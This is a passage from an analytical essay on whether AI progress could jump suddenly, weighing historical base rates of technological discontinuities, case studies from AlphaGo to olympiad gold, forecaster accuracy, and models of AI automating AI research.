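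Nuclear weapons are often cited as an example of a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. AI Impacts doubts that this threshold explains the size of the jump, and attributes it instead to the huge difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions. If that is right, the bomb is a precedent for discovering a new source of power, but only a weak precedent for Yudkowsky's claim that a small design change can produce general intelligence. An equally large jump in AI would probably need a method as different from today's as nuclear fission is from chemical reactions.

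The bomb also surprised the people best placed to foresee it. Grace found that nuclear weapons only superficially fit the previous section's theory, that developers spend so heavily to reach a valuable threshold that value for money stays smooth. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists did not generally think them possible, so nobody had weighed up the investment and decided to wait. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could. They were apparently already worth building when physicists discovered that they were possible. AI companies already expect AGI to be valuable, so only the method for building it could surprise them in this way.

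### AlexNet and computer chess

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The first was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label images. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry in the contest's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on whether the trend is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The contest was only two years old at the time, so all three estimates are based on a very short trend.

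AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses a much longer record, the yearly ratings of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose so regularly that a jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the usual rate, stands out. That jump came partly from faster computers, which the testers had introduced at about the same time as a strong new program.

These results are less reassuring than they sound, partly because AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years. AlexNet is therefore a null result, yet few people would call a new model's arrival gradual if it were six years ahead of everything else in its field. The chess list is also limited to programs running on standard hardware. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, ran on special hardware built by IBM, so the list can't show how far it was ahead of the programs people could buy.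 An AGI that a laboratory revealed on its own computers would resemble Deep Blue more than any program on that list.

### Two base rates from the same data

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year. At that rate, AI has about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next ten years. A forecaster can use this as a prior, a starting probability to adjust with evidence specific to AI.

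The investigation also found that, on average, 1.4% of new records in a trend were large, clear jumps. If AI sets twenty new records, the chance that at least one is such a jump is 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%.

The two answers differ because AI sets records far more often than the technologies in the investigation. Dividing 1.4% by 0.001 suggests that a typical trend had a new record about every 14 years, or less than one per decade. This is a rough estimate, since both figures are averages of each trend's rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 17 record-setting models in the four years to December 2025. At that rate, AI could set twenty records in under five years.

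Neither assumption is quite right for AI. Applying the yearly rate assumes that a year of AI research is no more likely to produce a large jump than a year of bridge-building. Applying the rate per record assumes that a slightly better chatbot is as likely to be a century ahead of its time as the next record-breaking bridge. The second assumption is harder to believe for a literal century of progress, because a record set three months after the last one would have to include all of that progress.

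AI Impacts also found that, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from large, clear jumps, and this figure is more relevant to AGI. If AGI corresponds to some level of capability, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere along the trend, there is about a 14% chance that such a jump carries AI past it. This estimate doesn't require assuming how often AI sets records.

These numbers are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends.

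Poor early data can make jumps look either more common or rarer than they were. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years each, perhaps only because nobody has found the machines that came before them. But long, badly documented periods make jumps look rarer per year. AI Impacts gets a yearly rate of only about 0.02% when it pools all the years in all its trends.

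The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere puts the same ship about 40 years ahead, because it remained the longest ship until 1899. He also found that a record flight around the world in 1931 was 11 years ahead of the trend in travel time, but about 40 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of travel time.

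### A less selective sample

Sempere later tried to remove the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading a little about each, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the jump or possible jump as big for 12 of the 50, and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 4 out of 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

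A member of the AI Impacts team thought that even 8% might be too high. Some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, and a broad field will often have had a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. His quick judgements are also open to dispute. He counted the transistor among the big jumps because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* replied that computing power per dollar had improved at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

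Sempere's yearly rate depends heavily on when he starts counting. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or about a 0.1% chance per year. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year.

For AI, he suggested a 30% chance that a large, clear jump ever happens and, if one does, perhaps a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these imply a 5% to 6% chance of a jump within ten years. He based the adjustment on his forecasting experience and said more thought might change it substantially.

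Another commenter on the same conversation objected that his base rate covers the whole development of a technology, whereas the debate about AGI concerns a jump at one particular point. The objection is sound and applies equally to AI Impacts' 32%, because a field can have a large jump in its history and still approach the level that matters in small steps. This is the main reason to prefer the 14% figure, which at least estimates how likely a given level is to fall inside a jump.

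### A century is the wrong size

A jump worth far less than a century of progress can still surprise the public. AI Impacts records a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress. At 1.25 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten years would be 150 points and a century would be 1,500. GPT-5 is only 24 points above GPT-4, so AI Impacts would not have recorded a jump even if a laboratory had gone from one to the other overnight.

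Money alone probably couldn't produce a jump large enough to meet the standard. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Developers were then increasing the computing power of their models so quickly that spending ten thousand times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. The reveal would still be dramatic, but AI Impacts wouldn't count that lead as even a moderate jump.

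The investigation is little help with jumps of one or two years. Of the 15 events that produced clear jumps, ten were more than a century ahead of trend and only five were ten to a hundred years ahead. Small jumps are surely more common than enormous ones, so the researchers probably couldn't tell most of the smaller ones from noise.

Measuring jumps in records instead of years gives a crude estimate for AI. If records in a typical trend came 14 years apart, a 100-year jump equaled about seven records of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven records take about 20 months. If jumps scale with the pace of a field, the 25% chance of a jump within twenty records refers to a jump of about 20 months of trend, close to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody has shown that jumps scale this way, and the selection of jumpy trends inflates the 25%. But the 0.1% yearly rate of century-long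 jumps is the wrong base rate for dismissing a 20-month jump in AI.

A lasting change in the rate of progress may matter as much as a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If AI jumps, the old trend may be a poor guide to the months that follow. Epoch AI's index suggests that the rate of AI progress has already changed once, around April 2024.

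One commenter on Sempere's post made a more basic criticism, that almost any development looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives afterwards. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to, but that didn't prepare anyone else. The commenter suggested asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers, as the effects of large ships were for Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed history over in this way. He had counted wartime radar as a jump even though engineers improved it in several steps, because those steps came so quickly. The commenter's test is close to the definition of a sudden reveal, which depends on what the public had seen before rather than on how smooth the developer's own graph was.

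## What could be seen before the largest jumps in AI

Historical base rates help a forecaster judge how likely a jump is, but five events in recent AI history are more useful for learning what to watch for before one. They are the Go program AlphaGo, the protein program AlphaFold 2, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with the chatbot that followed it, the first reasoning models, and the gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

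### AlphaGo, 2015–16

Go programs had been improving for decades. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, beat two of three trainee professionals, but each had given it an 11-stone head start, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Faster computers and a better way of searching possible moves then brought programs to a strong amateur level in about ten years. 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo* puts them about three handicap stones below the weakest professionals at that point, and says people typically expected closing the gap to take another ten years.

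In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. The last part, from weak professional to better than any living player, took less than two years.

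Outsiders had some warning of AlphaGo. In December 2014, a team that included two future AlphaGo developers published a neural network that beat an older Go program in 97% of games without searching ahead. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) describes a burst of progress elsewhere too. A Facebook program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached an even higher rank in January 2016.

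Forecasts varied widely. Rémi Coulom, who designed a leading Go program, thought a victory of this kind was about ten years away. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was one year too early.

Brundage thinks AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that much of its lead came from hardware. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, it would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. The earlier trend came from small teams with small computers, and outsiders didn't know how much more DeepMind was spending.

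DeepMind never sold AlphaGo. Players got a comparable tool in late 2017, when volunteers used DeepMind's published methods to build the free program Leela Zero. The program helped people play better, and the essayist Karlsson reports one group's explanation that, unlike AlphaGo, it showed the reasoning behind its moves.

### AlphaFold 2, 2020

Every two years since 1994, teams have competed to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed between about 30 and 40 for a decade. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in November 2020, according to DeepMind's announcement.

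Yudkowsky offered Christiano AlphaFold 2 as an example of a shock to specialists, but the specialists had seen its predecessor win a protein-structure prediction contest two years earlier. After that contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that the field had made about twice its usual progress. He guessed that if the pace continued, programs might get the overall shape of most proteins right in another four years, but it took only two.

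The size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends on whether the earlier trend includes the first AlphaFold. With it included, the best score rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018. At that rate, the next 28 points would have taken three years, so AlphaFold 2 came one year early. Compared with the nearly flat trend before 2018, it came decades early.

DeepMind published nothing about the program's new design before the contest, so even a specialist who expected rapid progress couldn't have tested it. In July 2021, about eight months after the contest, DeepMind released the code and a free database of predicted structures.

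### GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 2020–22

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, had 175 billion. Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had published formulas for how a model's error in predicting the next word falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. GPT-3's error was close to what the formulas predicted.

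The formulas didn't predict which abilities the lower error would bring. GPT-3 could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence, when given a few examples in its instructions. Someone who had read the formulas and knew that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 could have expected a much larger model, but would have had to guess its abilities. OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3 within two weeks of announcing it and ended the waiting list in November 2021.

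ChatGPT surprised far more people when OpenAI released it in November 2022, though it was a much smaller step in capability. Developers had been able to pay for models in the family behind it, GPT-3.5, since March. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training for conversation and put the model on a free website that anyone could use.

Newspapers called ChatGPT "shocking". Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares this reaction with a survey from six years earlier, in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and concludes that their forecasts were about right overall. Forecasts in a second survey, in mid-2022, were less accurate. Researchers thought AI was still years from writing a good essay for a school history class, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

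A system nearly as good as ChatGPT was already on sale when ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT was not a sudden reveal as defined here. Most people had never tried the earlier system. Public surprise is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has been hiding something.

### The first reasoning models, 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It reported that the full o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam, up from 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The first step to reasoning models was much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal to about three months of progress at the current rate.

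The change in the rate of progress was more important. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to early data and compares how well they predict later scores. On three of four measures, two lines work best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. At the rates in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the faster trend gains about seven more points a year than the slower one, which is nearly twice the size of o1-mini's original step.

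The three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change.

Outsiders had a few clues. In May 2023 OpenAI published work on rewarding a model for each correct step in a solution. Six months later Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff thought a secret project, Q*, might be a breakthrough towards AGI, and that the system could so far solve school-level mathematics problems. The report was right that something new was coming, but outsiders could not tell from it whether that was a better training method or AGI.

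Forecasters adjusted quickly once they saw results. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* looks at predictions for the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 24% in December 2024, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* finds that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3. The survey's final median was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

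Customers could use o1-preview on the day OpenAI announced it. They had to wait four months for o3.

### Olympiad gold, 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had failed to agree on most other bets, gave different odds that an AI would earn a gold medal at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

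In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was also about 8%.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were more doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute held it for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

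By April 2024 a program could solve 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. That July, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the full contest, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Even so, traders on a prediction market soon put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 69%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limits.

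This result would have astonished the superforecasters of 2022, but it was a small step for anyone who had followed the 2024 contest. AI missed gold by one point that year and solved one more problem the next.

Christiano lost on the gold medal but was right about the hardest problem, since neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 a year earlier, but under the rule he had set in advance, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year.

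The bet is modest evidence about the wider dispute. Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit, the amount a forecaster gets for giving the actual outcome twice the probability a rival did. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem-proving.

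By 2025 many companies were competing, and two of them announced the same score within days of each other. Christiano expects competition to produce this pattern, though he had been wrong about the date. Google gave subscribers a faster but weaker version of its model in August, while OpenAI said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

### When the choice of measure makes progress look sudden

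In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles with no instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All three scores come from the foundation, which uses 62.7% as its like-for-like result.

Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its usual rate of six or seven points in half a year. It gained 17 points in the about 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra, which Epoch AI scores at 167, or 16 points a year. A forecaster who watched only ARC-AGI-3 would have seen AI go from hopeless to competent in half a year, a jump that did not appear in the index.

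The two measures can give different results because a test score usually follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Epoch AI uses such a curve to estimate a model's ability from its answers to individual questions. A model far below a question's difficulty almost always fails, and one far above it almost always succeeds. If a model starts well below the difficulty and its ability rises in equal steps, its score hardly moves at first and then rises quickly, for example from 0.7% to 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

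Converting the ARC-AGI-3 scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, straightens the curve. The scores become about −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a gain of roughly one unit a month both before and after July. The conversion is rough, because ARC-AGI-3 also rewards solving a puzzle in few moves, but it suggests steady progress through the test's range. Without scores from before March, nobody can tell whether that pace was normal.

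The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecaster who compared the March score with the 99.9% would mistake the effect of different test conditions for progress.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) made a stronger claim about sudden progress. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Arithmetic was a standard example. The largest version of GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest got less than 10%.

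If abilities usually arrive that way, small experiments give little warning, and a laboratory could find that its newest model can do a job that its last one couldn't. But *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that harsh scoring creates most of the apparent jumps.

Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Its success rate rises to 17% at 70% accuracy per digit, 59% at 90%, and 95% at 99%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection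 of tests appeared under two kinds of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

The reply is convincing about many of the graphs, but customers often score harshly too, judging only the finished accounts. A laboratory that measures errors per step could therefore foresee a usable assistant well before those customers do.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

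Progress is hardest to forecast on tasks that AI can't do at all yet. A score of 0.50% on a new test, for example, gives a forecaster almost no trend to extend. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extending trends works best where models already have some minimal competence, and that on other tasks it is more useful to reason about how hard the task is likely to be.

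### Signs that led nowhere

All five histories end in a breakthrough, so almost any sign that came before one looks useful. A fair test also needs cases where similar signs appeared but no jump followed.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for conversation. After GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, a forecaster could reasonably have expected another large gain from a much larger model. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems on a mathematics exam, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, solved 87.3%. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that summer. Meta had a similar disappointment with its huge Llama 4 Behemoth. It previewed the model in April 2025, then postponed it and moved on to other models.

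Self-driving cars are an older example. By 2019 companies had spent billions of dollars, test cars had driven for years, and Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, then expanded it city by city. The early results were real, but getting the cars to handle rare situations safely took years.

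Promising small experiments can also lead nowhere. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a paper on capsule networks, which recognized handwritten digits very well and seemed to fix a known weakness in image recognition. They never replaced other methods on larger problems.

### How each sign performed

In the table, a hit is a sign that outsiders could see before a jump, a miss is a jump for which the sign was absent or misleading, and a false alarm is a sign with no jump after it.

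| Sign | Lead time | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and spending | 10 months for GPT-3 | Microsoft's investment before GPT-3 | AlphaGo's hardware, unknown to outsiders; o1's new training method | GPT-4.5; Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Small-scale results | 4 to 16 months | The 2014 Go network; the formulas before GPT-3; rewards for each step before o1 | AlphaFold 2's unpublished design | Capsule networks |
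| Partial benchmark scores | 1 to 5 years | Amateur-level Go programs; AlphaFold in 2018; 28 points at the 2024 olympiad | 2% on FrontierMath before o3; 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Leaks | 10 months for o1 | Reports of Q* | No clear leak before AlphaFold 2 | Rumours of a GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters |
| Developers' own forecasts | 2 months for AlphaGo | A hint from DeepMind's head in November 2015 | Coulom's ten years for Go | A million robotaxis by 2020 |

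Partial benchmark scores gave the longest warning, but only when they were well above zero. They can also mislead about timing. SWE-bench Verified tests how well models repair real software. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the best model would score 85% on it by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls actual progress on the test surprisingly slow.

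Spending shows that a developer expects a result, but not what the result will be. Spending data would have been most useful before AlphaGo, but outsiders couldn't see it then. Before GPT-4.5, spending raised false hopes. Small-scale results are better evidence of a new method, provided the developer publishes them. Companies that compete hard have less reason to publish.

Leaks are hard to score because people remember the ones that came true. Before GPT-4's release, a chart showing the model with 100 trillion parameters spread widely online, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people were begging to be disappointed. The Q* report was much better founded than the chart, but both circulated as hints of something close to AGI.

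Developers know things that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Their most important current forecast is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which the company has likened to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If nothing close to that exists by spring 2027, the forecast will be a prominent false alarm.

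The table can't show how often any of these signs is a false alarm, because it lists only well-known examples, not every occasion on which each sign appeared.

### Who underestimated recent progress

Even forecasters who saw the signs usually underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

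In a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, close to his 2030 forecast more than three years early. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

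Forecasts of how long a task AI could complete were closer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the panel expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track. He estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario.

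Most other scorings also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% to the observed results on three tests of language models and the olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. An analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had found that forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier tournament with prize money. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete. By early March, the forecast already looked too low.

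However, the survey of predictions for 2025 was nearly right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. The errors are concentrated in tests of mathematics, programming and other skills that developers train for, so they don't show that AI will also be able to do office work three years earlier than forecast.

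Todd attributes much of his error to how he made his forecasts rather than to a jump in AI progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would mean forecasting about 12 points a year instead of 15.5. After 18 months, the forecast would be about five points too low, which is a little over four months of progress at the faster rate. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, although on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

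He writes that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) finds that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. A forecaster who still assumes the old rate of progress will keep mistaking ordinary releases for jumps.

Forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. OpenAI had not released the model that produced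 it, whereas most of the other results that beat Todd's forecasts came from models that customers could soon use.

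## Whether automated research could speed up progress out of public view

A laboratory could get far ahead of its own products without a single breakthrough if its research sped up between two releases. This could happen through a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. This loop is now the main argument for expecting a sudden reveal. The arguments against sudden jumps do little to rule one out, because progress that looks smooth inside the laboratory can still look like a jump to outsiders.

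For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than laboratory staff were. The sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and seven of those 25 had published on self-improvement or related subjects.

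### How the loop works

A researcher at an AI company thinks of an improvement, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on the company's chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI assistant that writes the code shortens one of these steps. A better assistant might also analyse the results, and a better one still might choose the experiments. Some of the resulting improvements make the next model more capable, and others make it cheaper to run, so the company can afford to use more copies for research.

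The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is weak while people still do much of the work. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 80%, research would go at most five times as fast, and some limit would remain until AI could do everything.

A simple model of what might happen then assumes that AI does all the research and that a shortage of computing power doesn't slow it. Software efficiency is the AI performance a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, and r is the number of times this efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

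| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | 6, 12, 24 |

Even when AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if r is above one, and it slows down if r is below one. With r at 2, five doublings take about 17 months, while a laboratory that kept its initial speed would complete fewer than three in that time. The same formula gives infinitely many doublings before the end of the 21st month, which is impossible, so at some point either good ideas must become harder to find, which lowers r, or something other than research labour must run short.

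Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. A million AI researchers would still have to share the chips needed to test their ideas, and more thinking wouldn't cut a four-month training run to a week. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra researchers may have nothing useful to do.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built these limits into a much larger model in 2023. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the model ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all human jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, with most of the probability around 10,000 times. He then simulated how quickly developers would get from the 20%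 level to the 100% level as investors spent more and AI took over more of the research. His median estimate was about three years.

One of Davidson's sample calculations shows why he expected such speed. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling takes 100 times as many, or 4 million. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could run about 100 million copies of the AGI on a tenth of the chips that trained it. If each copy did as much research as one person, the next doubling would take about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month.

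The model then reduces this speed with a parameter called ρ, which describes how well one input to research can replace another. Davidson set it at −0.5, the value he thought fitted the most similar cases in economics. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and computing power stays fixed. With ρ at −0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes research only 3.3 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it four times as fast. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a laboratory could have millions of AI researchers and still progress at a speed that outsiders might recognise.

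Alexander tried different settings in an interactive version of the model. He found it hard to prevent an explosion of progress by changing one or two numbers within the range that ordinary economics suggests, but a preset that made many assumptions more conservative did prevent it. He also warned that every number in the model is at best an educated guess.

The model's dates have become less plausible since it was published. In it, investors recognize AI's potential around 2034 and human-level AI arrives around 2043. Alexander already thought the first date was far too late a few months after the report appeared. Davidson later studied what software improvements alone could do once AI had fully automated AI research. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The first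 outcome corresponds to an internal pace above three in the gap formula.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

AI labs have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

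The 26% figure measures how much of the research Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because staff also use Claude for work they lead themselves, or smaller, because Claude may be leading the less important projects. Extrapolating the trend, Todd expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to come close to full automation by the end of that year. The last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first quarter of the work, so a six-month trend is weak evidence for the later date.

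Anthropic was more cautious about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its new production code and that AI made its research significantly faster. But it did not yet believe that research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

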